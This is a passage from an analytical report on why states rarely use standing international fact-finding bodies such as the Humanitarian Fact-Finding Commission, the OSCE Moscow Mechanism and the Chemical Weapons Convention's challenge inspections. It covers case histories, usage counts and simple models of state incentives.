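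The withdrawal removed 76 pairs of states from the Commission's advance coverage, including Russia and Ukraine, which were in a full-scale war just over two years later. The ministry had written that Russia could still cooperate by consent, but The Practical Guide records no reply from either government to the Commission's offer of March 2022. Germany reported to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that it had backed the offer politically.

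### Gaza, 2024

The second investigation concerned an Israeli strike in Gaza on 1 April 2024 that hit a convoy of the aid organisation World Central Kitchen and killed seven people, including Damian Soból, a Polish citizen. Within a week the Commission had written to governments whose citizens had died, offering its good offices. Poland accepted on 11 April and signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June. The Polish government (2024) said that the Commission could help explain the incident "in an expeditious and fair manner".

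As in 2017, the ordinary procedure was not available, because Poland was not a party to the war and Israel had neither joined Protocol I nor agreed to an inquiry. Poland could ask the Commission to establish the facts, but its request gave the investigators no right to Israeli evidence.

This was probably a greater handicap than in Luhansk. Garraway pointed out that the basic facts of the strike did not seem to be in dispute, and that the procedures leading up to it would be harder to establish. An Israeli military inquiry had found that its forces misidentified an aid worker as a gunman. World Central Kitchen said it had coordinated the convoy's movements with the military, but this information seemed never to have reached the drone operators. The investigators in Luhansk could learn a great deal from a wrecked vehicle and a crater, but investigators could not learn from a wreck why a message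 did not reach a drone operator. The records that might explain it belonged to the Israeli military.

The Commission delivered its report on 18 October 2024, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025). The report is confidential, so outsiders do not know what the Commission found or whether Israel cooperated. The Commission told the UN committee only that the Polish government approved of the report. That approval is weak evidence of the report's quality, since Poland was the client and Israel's conduct was at issue.

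The report, whatever it contains, did not end the dispute. On 19 August 2026 Poland learned that Israel's military authorities had discontinued their investigation of the strike. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *MFA statement* (2026) that it was greatly disappointed, and it criticised the steps taken so far to clarify what had happened and why. It summoned the Israeli ambassador and told him that Polish prosecutors in Przemyśl had been conducting a parallel investigation.

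The Commission has since looked for more work of this kind. In its statement to the UN committee, it offered to help the United Nations whenever parties to a conflict attack peacekeepers. The victims' employers and governments are the most likely to want such attacks investigated, and the good offices route lets them ask for an investigation without first persuading the belligerents. Braverman expects an "upcoming watershed moment" for the Commission, though her count, published in April 2026, was two investigations in thirty-five years.

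## Have other treaty procedures for inquiry been used more?

The Article 90 procedure has led to only two completed investigations in thirty-five years, but several comparable procedures have done less. Governments have been creating ways to investigate disputed facts since before the First World War, and the table covers nine of them. One belongs to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which rules on law as well as fact, but states accept the court's jurisdiction through a declaration very like the one in Article 90. A "use" means that someone formally started the procedure, whether or not it produced a finding.

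| Procedure | Standing? | Form of consent | Who may trigger it | Available from | Uses to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan treaties | Yes, one commission per pair of states | Automatic on joining | The two governments; the commission may offer its services | 1913 onwards | 1 known |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 41 | Yes (committee) | Separate declaration, reciprocal | A state that has declared | 1979 | None known |
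| Racial discrimination convention, Article 11 | Committee yes, conciliation commission no | Automatic on joining | Any party | 1969 | 3 |
| Convention against Torture, Article 20 | Yes (committee) | Automatic unless a state opts out on joining | The committee itself | 1987 | 10 published |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Yes (inspectorate) | Automatic on joining | Any party | 1997 | None known |
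| OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration | Yes (list of members) | Joining a separate convention; further consent for arbitration | Any party to that convention | 1994 | None known |
| OSCE Moscow Mechanism | List of experts yes, missions no | Given once by all OSCE states together | One state may ask; a group may send a mission without the target's consent | 1991 | 18 |
| Espoo Convention, inquiry commission | No, but fixed rules | Automatic on joining | Either state concerned | 1997 | 1 known |
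| ICJ optional clause | Yes (court) | Separate declaration, reciprocal | A state that has declared | 1946 | Several dozen |

Some of these counts are more certain than others. *Human dimension mechanism*, a page kept by the OSCE's human rights office (ODIHR), lists seventeen uses of the Moscow Mechanism up to January 2026, and 41 governments started an eighteenth in May. The Committee against Torture conducts its inquiries confidentially, so its figure includes only those whose results it has made public. The ICJ total depends on how one counts cases in which the applicant relied on a treaty as well as on the two states' declarations.

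### Opting in and joining automatically

Two UN treaties from the mid-1960s, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the racial discrimination convention, let one state complain that another is breaking the treaty. The complaint goes to a committee of independent experts, which tries to bring the two governments to a settlement. Article 41 of the Covenant applies only between states that have each made a separate declaration accepting the procedure, as about 50 have. Article 11 of the racial discrimination convention applies to all 182 parties from the day they join.

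If the two governments do not settle, the racial discrimination convention provides for a conciliation commission. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an amicable solution in the universal human rights system*, the commission's report must include findings on all questions of fact. Under the Covenant, both states must consent again before such a commission can begin, even though both have already made declarations.

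There is no known complaint under Article 41. Article 11 of the racial discrimination convention also went unused for about half a century, until Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on 8 March 2018 and Palestine complained about Israel on 23 April. According to a UN release reproduced in The Red Velvet Lawyer's *Qatar Gets Important Ruling from the UN Committee* (2019), a committee member stressed that no UN treaty body had received a complaint from one state against another before. *Inter-state communications before UN treaty bodies*, from the British international law institute BIICL, names six UN human rights treaties that allow such complaints. Of the six, only the racial discrimination convention requires every state that joins to accept the procedure, and it was the first that any state used.

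That seems to favour automatic consent, but the two procedures have very different reach. Fifty declarations make 1,225 pairs of states that can complain about each other, while 182 parties make 16,471 pairs. Suppose that every pair were equally likely to produce a complaint in any given year, whichever treaty applied. Article 11 has had three complaints in 57 years, and Article 41 has been available for 47, so the number of complaints to expect under Article 41 would be:

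$$3 \times \frac{1225 \times 47}{16471 \times 57} \approx 0.18$$

If states that have opted in were just as willing to complain as states that are bound automatically, the expected number of complaints would be 0.18, so zero would still be by far the most likely result. This calculation is rough because it applies today's membership to the whole period. Automatic consent may help mainly by covering the states that end up in disputes. Qatar could not have taken its case to the Covenant's committee, because neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates had joined the Covenant at all.

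The three complaints also moved slowly. The committee took until August 2019 to decide that it had jurisdiction over Qatar's complaints and could hear them. Qatar asked to suspend both cases after the Gulf states reconciled in January 2021, and the conciliation commissions ruled on the requests that March, three years after Qatar filed the complaints. Palestine's case began with an argument over whether Palestine and Israel had treaty relations, and the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *Inter-state communication submitted by the State of Palestine against Israel* (2019) settled only jurisdiction, almost twenty months after the complaint. So even with automatic consent, a state could still dispute whether the procedure applied, as Russia could have done over eastern Ukraine.

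### Complaints by states and inquiries by a committee

The Convention against Torture has both an opt-in complaint procedure and an inquiry procedure that its committee can start itself. Under Article 21, states that have made a separate declaration can complain about each other, but none is known to have done so. Under Article 20, the committee can open a confidential inquiry when it receives reliable information containing well-founded indications that a state is systematically practising torture. This information often comes from human rights groups. A state can avoid Article 20 only by opting out when it joins, as China, Israel and Saudi Arabia did.

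The committee has published the results of ten inquiries into nine countries, including two into Egypt. Article 20 and Article 21 are unusually easy to compare because the treaty, the committee and the period are the same. But Article 20 both covers states by default and does not need a government to make the accusation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference.

No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that any party can demand of any site in another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. When reports of chemical attacks came from Syria, governments turned to specially created missions instead. A procedure that doesn't need the accused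 state's consent can therefore still go unused if it depends on another government to start it.

This makes the committee's power to act on its own information the more likely explanation for the ten inquiries. That power also lets outsiders prompt an inquiry. A medical charity such as MSF could not ask the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to open an inquiry into the Kunduz attack, but a charity with evidence of systematic torture can send it to the Committee against Torture, which may act on it but does not have to. The committee's members can visit a country only if the state agrees, and Egypt refused. Ten published inquiries in 39 years is about one every four years, which is very few given how widespread torture is.

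### The OSCE Court and the Moscow Mechanism

Within a few years of the end of the Cold War, European and North American governments created two procedures that now belong to the OSCE, the security organisation that commissioned the Luhansk investigation. One is the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration in Geneva, a standing body that has never had a case. More than thirty of the 57 OSCE states have joined the convention that established it, but Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have not. A party can bring another party before a conciliation commission without asking for further consent, and the commission would then examine the dispute and propose terms. Arbitration, which would end in a binding award, requires further consent.

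The Moscow Mechanism, which dates from 1991, uses missions of up to three experts rather than a court or permanent commission. ODIHR keeps the list of experts and supports the missions. Ordinarily, a state asks ODIHR to find out whether another state will invite a mission to examine a human rights problem. If the second state refuses, the first can send a mission anyway with the support of five others. Ten states together can skip the request when they see a particularly serious threat. When 23 governments used the procedure against Georgia, Caucasus Watch's *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism* (2026) explained that the state under investigation may choose one of the experts from ODIHR's list.

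Governments used the mechanism seven times between 1992 and 2011, and not at all in the next seven years. They have used it eleven times since November 2018, including five times in the first sixteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Security and Human Rights Monitor attributes the increase after the invasion to paralysis elsewhere in the OSCE, where most decisions require consensus and Russia can block them. The mechanism does not require consensus. The European Leadership Network (2025) also lists the consensus rule, along with a lack of political will and money, among the reasons OSCE tools have achieved less than they might.

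Six of the eighteen uses concern Russia's conduct in Ukraine, and all six followed the ordinary procedure. The UK government's *Joint Statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026) announced the latest in May, an inquiry into Russia's militarisation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children. The 41 governments behind the statement asked ODIHR to approach Ukraine, rather than Russia, about inviting the experts. The injured state was therefore the host, as Poland was the client in the World Central Kitchen investigation. The experts could work with Ukrainian witnesses and records but had no access to Russian ones.

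Russia refused to cooperate with the mission, as it had with the earlier ones, but the three experts still produced a report. They found that the indoctrination was a systematic state policy that might amount to a crime against humanity, according to Kravchenko in *The OSCE Moscow Mechanism has recognized that Russiaʼs militarization of Ukrainian children*. In 1993, by contrast, a refusal to cooperate prevented the mission to Serbia and Montenegro from doing any of its work. The later missions could probably do theirs because so much of the evidence was outside Russia's control, including Ukrainian records and satellite and internet research by outside groups. An investigator whose only evidence is in the accused party's files would be in a position closer to that of the 1993 mission.

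The large gap between no cases and eighteen does not mean that a standing body is worse than an ad hoc one. The Court settles disputes between two states, while the mechanism lets many states examine how one state treats people. Making an accusation is also politically harder at the Court, because a government must act alone against its neighbour, whereas groups of ten or more governments started fourteen of the eighteen Moscow procedures. Even a state that has just been a target can find the mechanism useful. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, dismissed the mission to his country as "a Russian mechanism" in January 2026, but in May Georgia was one of the 41 governments that invoked the mechanism over Ukraine's children.

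### The optional clause and Article 90

Article 36(2) of the ICJ's Statute, known as the optional clause, lets a state accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The declaration applies "ipso facto and without special agreement" towards any other state "accepting the same obligation", and Article 90 uses the same words. The optional clause has not fallen into disuse, so requiring separate, reciprocal declarations is not enough on its own to make a procedure go unused.

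The optional clause of the International Court of Justice's Statute has produced several dozen cases, including Nicaragua's against the United States in 1984 and Australia's against Japan over whaling in 2010. About 74 of the 193 UN members have declarations in force under the clause, so it covers 5,402 of 37,056 ordered pairs of states, or 14.6%, compared with 19.7% for Article 90. The true figure is lower because many states have excluded particular kinds of dispute. As with Article 90, the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force.

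States have withdrawn from the two procedures for different reasons. France ended its declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States ended its declaration in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it. Both left because other states had used the Court against them. Russia withdrew from the Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission's procedure, complaining that the Commission was hardly used.

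The ICJ differs from the Commission in ways that may matter more than the form of consent. It hears legal disputes of almost any kind, including peacetime disputes over boundaries and fishing, while the Commission's inquiries cover only serious violations in war. A successful applicant to the ICJ gets a public judgment that binds the other side, whereas a state that requested an inquiry under Article 90 would get a report that its opponent could keep secret. The ICJ's clause has also been available for more than twice as long. The comparison therefore rules out the simplest explanation for why the Commission has been used so little, but it does not show which other explanation is correct.

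### The Letelier and Moffitt commission

William Jennings Bryan became US Secretary of State in 1913 and negotiated a series of bilateral treaties that he hoped would delay wars long enough to prevent them. The UK government's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) contains the usual terms. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute of any kind, the two governments had to refer it to a permanent commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and they agreed on the fifth. The commission had a year to report, during which neither side could begin hostilities, but afterwards both were free to act as they chose.

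As written, this procedure was much stronger than Article 90. It needed no separate declaration, the governments promised the commission "all the means and facilities" it required, and the commissioners could offer their services without a request if all five agreed.

Governments then largely forgot about the Bryan treaties. In June 1955 the Sydney Morning Herald's *Discovery Made in U.S. Archives* reported that the State Department had at least 32 valid Bryan treaties in its files and that nobody had ever invoked one. President Eisenhower had just filled a seat on the American-Swedish commission that had been empty for 11 years. When reporters asked about the commission, a press officer told them he had never heard of it. It had elected a chairman but had never met. In 1939 the State Department had suggested that the Soviet government appoint members to the commission that Bryan had agreed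 with Tsarist Russia, and Moscow replied that the treaty had "lost its significance".

The one known use came half a century later. On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador and cabinet minister, and his assistant Ronni Moffitt, and injured her husband Michael. The United States held Chile responsible. Chile's Supreme Court refused to extradite the officials whom American prosecutors wanted, and Chile rejected the authority of a US court that had ruled against it in a civil suit in 1980. On 12 January 1989 the United States invoked its Bryan treaty with Chile, in force for almost 73 years, "to investigate and report upon the facts" of the deaths.

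That investigation never took place. Chile replied that it had already proposed eight times that an international body decide whether the American court had jurisdiction, and it suggested a joint study of whether the old treaty was still available. Chile returned to democratic government in 1990, and on 11 June the two states agreed that Chile, without admitting liability, would pay the families what it would have owed if it were liable. Under the agreement, the amount of this payment would be "the sole question" for the commission.

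The treaty provided for a permanent body, but the same agreement named its five commissioners, so the governments chose them for this case, much as they would have for an ad hoc inquiry. The United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) reproduces the agreement and the decision. The commission first met on 4 October 1991, after the Chilean Congress had approved the arrangement. It held no hearings and worked from 433 pages of confidential written argument, not counting annexes. On 11 January 1992, nearly three years after the American request, it unanimously awarded $2,611,892.

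The commissioners established some facts, mainly about what the victims would have earned. They considered whether Letelier would have stayed at the Washington research institute where he worked, become an international banker or gone home in 1990 to serve as a minister, ambassador or senator. They awarded his widow and sons $1.2 million for lost financial support. They did not ask who had ordered the bombing. Francisco Orrego Vicuña, the Chilean commissioner, wrote in a separate opinion that the commission had no power to establish any responsibility and that a payment of this kind did not imply any.

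He also rejected the complaint in Chile that the proceedings were a mock trial, since both sides had contested the relevant points of law and fact. That is a fair defence of the commission's work on compensation, but it does not change what the two governments had removed from its mandate. The treaty may have given them a convenient and respectable way to end the dispute. The change of government in Chile seems a more obvious reason for the settlement, but the decision does not show which explanation is right. Criminal responsibility was left to Chile's own courts. The table therefore counts one use of the Bryan treaties, but they have yet to produce a report on the disputed facts of an incident.

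### The Bystroe Canal

The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on cross-border environmental damage, requires a state to notify and consult its neighbours before going ahead with a project that is likely to cause them significant harm. A state can avoid this duty by maintaining that no such harm is likely. If a neighbour disagrees, either state can put that single question to an inquiry commission. Each side appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a third as president. If one side fails to cooperate, an official of the UN's regional commission for Europe can make any missing appointment, and the inquiry can continue without that side.

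The procedure came into use over a dispute about the Danube Delta, which Ukraine and Romania share. In 2004 Ukraine began dredging a shipping canal through its part of the delta, along the Bystroe branch, to link the river with the Black Sea. Romania objected and asked for an inquiry.

The commission published its report on 10 July 2006. All its members, including the Ukrainian expert, concluded that the canal was likely to have significant harmful effects across the border and that the Convention therefore applied. According to a US embassy cable from that month, which Scoop published, the main effects were that dredging would destroy floodplain where fish spawned and birds nested, increase sediment in the water downstream and muddy the Black Sea where ships dumped the spoil. Romanian officials told the embassy they expected Ukraine to comply.

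Dredging resumed on 4 November, less than four months after the report. The dredger was clearing stretches from the project's first phase that had since silted up, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) from the ICPDR, the commission that oversees protection of the Danube. The Espoo Convention has no sanctions for a state that ignores a finding. Talks between the two countries had stalled by early 2008, although the ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) then described a turn towards dialogue.

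The finding did not stop the first phase. WWF, the conservation organisation, later wrote that ships were using the completed first phase but that Ukraine had not begun the second, which included further deepening and a dike into the sea. The inquiry may not have caused that delay, since large canal projects stall for many reasons. Its lasting effect on later planning is easier to trace. When Ukrainian developers prepared an environmental impact assessment, they used the commission's conclusions as their guide to the most important cross-border effects. The project was still going through public consultation in November 2023, according to the Ukrainian Sea Ports Authority's *Report on the Public Discussion of the planned activity* (2023).

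Of the cases here, this one comes closest to what a fact-finding body for disputed commitments would do. One side could start it without a fresh agreement, the question was narrow and technical, and the treaty already specified what would follow if the answer was yes. The unanimous result was hard to dismiss as partisan because the commission included an expert from each side. The commission also had an advantage that investigators of past events often lack, because it was predicting the effects of a canal on a river that both countries could study.

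Environmental groups could not start the Espoo inquiry themselves, but they could complain under a separate European wildlife treaty, as the Danube Environment Forum did in 2004. The Council of Europe's *Bystroe Estuary Canal* records site visits in 2004 and 2008 and a case file that stayed open until 2016.

### How much these numbers can prove

A count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, its rate could still be up to about 3/*n* per year at the usual 95% confidence level. For Article 41, unused for 47 years, that upper limit is about one complaint every sixteen years. For challenge inspections, it is about one every ten. The racial discrimination convention had gone 48 years without a complaint by 2017, then received three in 2018.

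Article 11 has drawn three complaints and Article 41 none, but the difference could easily be chance, even before allowing for the number of states that each procedure covers. Article 11 has been open for 57 years and Article 41 for 47. If states were equally likely to use either procedure in any year, the probability that all three complaints would fall under Article 11 is (57/104)³, or about 16%. Qatar's two complaints arose from one dispute, and counting them as one raises the probability to 30%.

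The torture inquiries pass this test. Articles 20 and 21 have existed for the same number of years, so if each case were equally likely to fall under either one, the probability that all ten would fall under Article 20 is one in 1,024. The gap between the Moscow Mechanism and the OSCE Court is also too large to be luck, even if the six uses from one war are counted as one, which reduces the total from eighteen to thirteen. But the test can establish only that two rates differ, not which of the several differences between the procedures in each pair explains the gap.

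Nobody knows how many disputes each procedure could have handled, so a low count may reflect a shortage of suitable disputes as well as reluctance to use the procedure. The nine procedures are also not a random sample, since they include well-known failures and one famous court.

Within these limits, how states consent to a procedure is a poor predictor of how often it is used. Of the procedures that states must opt into, two have had no cases and one has had dozens. Those that bind every party automatically and rely on a single government to complain have had between zero and three cases each. The two inquiry procedures with ten or more uses, Article 20 and the Moscow Mechanism, either need no government to make the accusation or let many governments make it together. This pattern fits the idea that how a procedure is triggered matters more than how states consent to it, but the idea came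 from these same nine records, so they cannot be used to test it.

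## Why do states so rarely use inquiry bodies they have already set up?

By 2001 the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission had existed for ten years and nobody had called on it, although violations of humanitarian law had been frequent. One of its members asked that year whether it had been stillborn. Condorelli (2001), in *La Commission internationale humanitaire d'établissement des faits*, concluded that its main defect was its purely bilateral, consent-based design. Under the treaty, one government must accuse another, and both must have accepted the procedure. He thought experience showed that states, especially at war, refuse to deal with each other in this way.

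According to Braverman, many commissioners have said that governments wrote the consent rules to keep the Commission from ever operating. That can be only partly true, because the governments that wanted compulsory inquiries accepted the same text. It also can't explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators made such inspections very hard to block. Other explanations concern the incentives of the governments that could use these procedures.

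### The choice to declare

A state that expects to be accused has good reason not to make a declaration. Suppose that its government weighs what a declaration would gain against what it would risk. It should declare if

$$V + R > pC$$

Here *V* is the value of being able to demand inquiries of others, and *R* is the benefit to the state's reputation. *p* is the probability that the declaration leads to an inquiry into the state's own conduct, and *C* is the expense, embarrassment and loss of secrets that inquiry would bring. Only inquiries that would not happen without the declaration count towards *p*, so a state that the UN would investigate anyway risks less by declaring.

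The numbers in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Cautious state | Risky state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of demanding inquiries (*V*) | 2 | 5 |
| Reputation (*R*) | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of being investigated (*p*) | 2% | 30% |
| Cost of being investigated (*C*) | 50 | 50 |
| Total benefit (*V* + *R*) | 4 | 7 |
| Expected cost (*pC*) | 1 | 15 |
| Decision | Declares | Stays out |

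The risky state has more disputes, so it would get more use out of the right to demand inquiries, but it still stays out. It would join only if the reputational benefit rose from 2 to more than 10.

This example assumes that all of a state's likely opponents have declared. If only a share *q* of them have, reciprocity reduces both the value of the right and the risk of being investigated:

$$qV + R > qpC$$

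The cautious state declares whatever *q* is. The risky state declares if 5*q* + 2 is greater than 15*q*, which is true when fewer than a fifth of its likely opponents have declared. Declaring then improves its reputation at little risk, and it has a reason to withdraw if more opponents join. A body could therefore collect many declarations and still have no cases, because some states declare only when they expect that nobody can use the declaration against them.

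The calculation also shows why lawyers argue over whether a state that has made no declaration can demand an inquiry into one that has. In Verfassungsblog's *The Sleeping Beauty Has Awoken* (2024), Celia Schmadl explains that this would make the parties unequal, because the state without a declaration could impose an inquiry that it could refuse if the roles were reversed. If such demands were allowed, the risky state in the example would face the full expected cost of 15 for a benefit of at most 7, so it would never declare.

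The list of declarations partly fits this account. The United States, China, France, Syria and Ethiopia are not on it. But Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina both declared in 1992, during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, and Colombia declared in 1995, during an internal conflict. A government that expects to be the victim may value the right to demand inquiries enough to accept the risk.

No state requested an inquiry in two cases where both sides had made declarations, so a shortage of declarations cannot explain those cases either. Russia and Ukraine had both made declarations by the time of the Kerch Strait clash. Croatia and Bosnia had both made them by October 1993, when Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the village of Stupni Do. A UN tribunal later found prima facie evidence that Croatian army units had been fighting the Bosnian government in the area.

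### Who makes the accusation

Challenge inspections bind every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they may reveal other reasons why states hold back. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and that Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base. Neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker expected governments deciding whether to request one to weigh the risk of a retaliatory request and the need to protect intelligence sources. The accused government could in return choose one of the accuser's sites, where inspectors could spend up to 84 hours.

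A similar fear put off the Tamil Tigers, the Sri Lankan rebel group. They briefly considered referring alleged violations by government forces to the Fact-Finding Commission, but lost interest when they realised that the government might have claims against them too.

A government outside the dispute has much less to fear from an inquiry, and Article 90 allows it to request one. Condorelli pointed out that observers often overlook this option. No outside government used it over the Kerch Strait. MSF, the charity whose hospital in Kunduz was bombed by US forces, complained in a speech reproduced by CounterVortex that governments had been "too polite or afraid to set a precedent".

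An outside government would harm its diplomatic relations by making the accusation, while others would get most of the benefits. It would also have to advance all the expenses of the inquiry, which Condorelli thought discouraged requests. The expense is probably the smaller obstacle, since an inquiry costs little compared with a national budget.

States' reluctance to confront each other also seems to matter outside wartime. In *Inter-state complaints under the African human rights system*, Viljoen (2024) attributes the small number of complaints between African states partly to a culture of non-intervention and a preference for less confrontational ways of settling disputes. He also mentions growing confidence in the International Court of Justice, delays in an earlier case and widespread ignorance of the procedure.

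Governments do accuse each other under some procedures. BIICL's *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law* describes the European Court of Human Rights' case law on such disputes as "relatively abundant". Leach's *On inter-state litigation and armed conflict cases in Strasbourg* (2021) says European governments were reluctant to bring these cases until conflicts in eastern Europe led to a surge. A government has little goodwill left to protect once relations have broken down, so politeness is a poor explanation for why states at war haven't used the Fact-Finding Commission, though it may explain why their neighbours haven't.

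The International Labour Organization lets worker and employer delegates, as well as governments, file complaints that can lead to a commission of inquiry. The textbook *International Human Rights* counts 14 such commissions under a procedure that dates from 1919. That rate is still low, but it fits the idea that more cases arise when governments are not the only ones who can file complaints.

### What the accuser gets

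A government that requests an inquiry under Article 90 gets a non-binding report that its opponent can stop the Commission from publishing, so it may prefer a more useful procedure. Ukraine refused the Commission's help after the Kerch Strait clash but went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in April 2019. The following month the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ships and their crews, which a fact-finding body could not have done.

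The secrecy rule in Article 90 may deter accusers less than one would expect. Condorelli reads it as binding only the Commission, so a government could publish the report it received without breaching the treaty. But that government would have to accept that its opponent could also publish the report if the findings were unwelcome.

Braverman defends confidentiality because it might persuade the accused to hand over information. Whether an attack was lawful often depends on what the commander knew beforehand, and armed forces are more likely to share that if they are certain the report will stay private. Schmadl agrees that secrecy can build trust. This argument is plausible, but confidentiality helps only after someone has requested an inquiry, and it makes the result less useful to the government that must make the request. The Commission's known offers also include no example of an accused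 government agreeing to an inquiry because the result would be confidential.

### Consent after the event

Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser argue in *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018), an ICRC blog post written in their personal capacity, that governments are reluctant to expose facts that could show a violation. A government does not know before an incident whether an inquiry would hurt it, but it often knows afterwards. The cautious state in the table faces an expected loss of 1 when it considers a declaration. If its forces then commit a serious violation and someone asks it to consent to an inquiry, agreeing would bring a loss of 50.

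This explains the refusals that followed many of the Commission's offers better than it explains the lack of formal requests. Braverman counts 79 inquiries that UN bodies have set up since 1963. The state under investigation expressly consented to only five of them, as Togo did in 2000 and Timor-Leste did in 2006. That share probably makes states look more unwilling than they are, because the UN bodies could usually proceed without consent and may not always have sought it.

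Governments can try to take back advance consent, even though it is meant to stop them from changing their minds. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them no right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. When the US Congress prepared to implement the treaty, both houses nevertheless passed language allowing the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology.

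### Should a refusal count as an admission?

In theory, public suspicion could make formal consent unnecessary. Suppose every accused government knows what it did and can prove it to an inquiry without expense or other burden. The governments with the cleanest records will agree to be investigated. Observers will then think worse of those that refuse, so the next cleanest will agree in order to distinguish themselves from the rest. This continues until only the worst offenders refuse, and observers treat refusal as an admission. Economists call this process unravelling, and have long used it to explain why sellers of good products disclose their quality.

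The argument fails if enough innocent governments also refuse. Let *g* be the share of accused governments that are guilty, and suppose that all of these refuse. If a share *i* of the innocent governments also refuse, the probability that a government that refuses is guilty is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)i}$$

Suppose the probability of guilt before a refusal, *g*, is 30% (an invented figure). If no innocent government refuses, a refusal proves guilt. If 5% of innocent governments refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to about 90%. If 80% of them refuse, it rises to only 35%, barely above the original 30%.

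An innocent government may refuse an inquiry because it distrusts the investigators, or because it wants to keep military secrets from the enemy, protect intelligence sources or avoid a precedent that would bind it in a worse case. After the Kerch Strait clash, both Ukraine and Russia refused the Commission's help, although Russia had seized the ships. A refusal in such a case is very weak evidence of who was at fault.

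Observers also have to know that a government has refused before they can draw conclusions from the refusal. The Commission kept its early approaches confidential, so governments could turn it down without outsiders knowing. Publishing the offers makes refusal slightly more damaging to a government's reputation, but the damage is small when almost every government refuses.

Unravelling, in which innocent parties accept inquiries and refusal therefore suggests guilt, would work better if accepting were normal and carried little burden. A body could protect sensitive evidence and limit an inquiry to one narrow question, which would give innocent parties fewer reasons to refuse. Early acceptances might then lead to more, but only if there were enough of them to make the remaining refusals look suspicious.

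### Other places to take a complaint

Governments that want an inquiry can often get one from a political body and influence its terms. A majority at the UN can set up an inquiry without the accused state's consent and decide what the investigators examine and whether the report is public. Azzarello and Niederhauser think states have less incentive to turn to the Fact-Finding Commission when human rights bodies are already investigating.

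An early example is the former Yugoslavia, where the ICRC repeatedly urged the warring parties to take their complaints to the Fact-Finding Commission, but at least one party always declined. In October 1992 the UN Security Council asked for a new commission of experts instead. Two of the new commission's five members also belonged to the Fact-Finding Commission, so the Council clearly did not bypass the existing body for lack of suitable people. Aksenova and Bergsmo see the new commission as the start of a trend towards fact-finding that does not depend on the will of particular states. The UN has since relied on many separate inquiries rather than a single specialised body.

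In March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UN Human Rights Council created an inquiry whose mandate already described Russia's conduct as aggression. The inquiry was to identify those responsible where possible and recommend ways to hold them to account. The Fact-Finding Commission offered its services that same month, but no reply is on record. Governments that wanted to condemn Russia had little reason to choose the Commission's confidential procedure, which needed Russia's cooperation.

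The Human Rights Council has ordered 36 of the 79 UN inquiries, or almost two a year since it began work in 2006. This is good evidence that governments want disputed facts investigated, and that the Commission's inactivity is not due to a lack of demand. But competition from another forum can't explain every unused procedure. In the Kunduz case, the alternative was the US military's own investigation, which MSF did not accept as sufficient.

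### When disuse feeds on itself

A body without cases struggles to attract the attention that might bring it cases. When MSF asked for an inquiry into the Kunduz attack, even experienced journalists had to look the Commission up, according to The World's *Nobody knows anything about the organization investigating the Kunduz hospital tragedy* (2015). Azzarello and Niederhauser also point out that the Commission's independence from the UN and the Red Cross means that no large organisation supports it. Russia later cited the Commission's inactivity as a reason to withdraw, and its withdrawal removed potential cases and made further inactivity more likely.

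In 2002, Tucker wrote that some officials and analysts also feared that challenge inspections would lose credibility unless someone used the procedure soon. In 2021, Masterson, a researcher at the Arms Control Association, was still urging states to set a precedent.

However, neglect can't be the original cause. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had inspectors carrying out routine inspections, and by 2002 at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections, but governments still did not use the procedure. The damage from neglect isn't necessarily permanent either, since the Fact-Finding Commission got its first investigation after 26 years. Money and publicity would probably help a body that governments already had some reason to use.

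### Could disuse mean success?

An inquiry body can be useful even if states never use it. John Bolton, then the US official responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in January 2002 that challenge inspections deterred violations as well as helping to establish facts. A government that knows inspectors could arrive at any site may decide not to build a weapons factory, and that decision would not appear in any record of inspections.

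A procedure can also encourage settlement. If both sides can predict what an inquiry would find, the accused can avoid one by correcting the problem first. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, writes that the threat of an international complaint can sometimes be enough to make a state act. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have resolved many failures to comply without a challenge inspection. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes informal clarifications, technical assistance visits and deadlines set by the treaty organisation's Executive Council. Trapp thinks these methods worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria.

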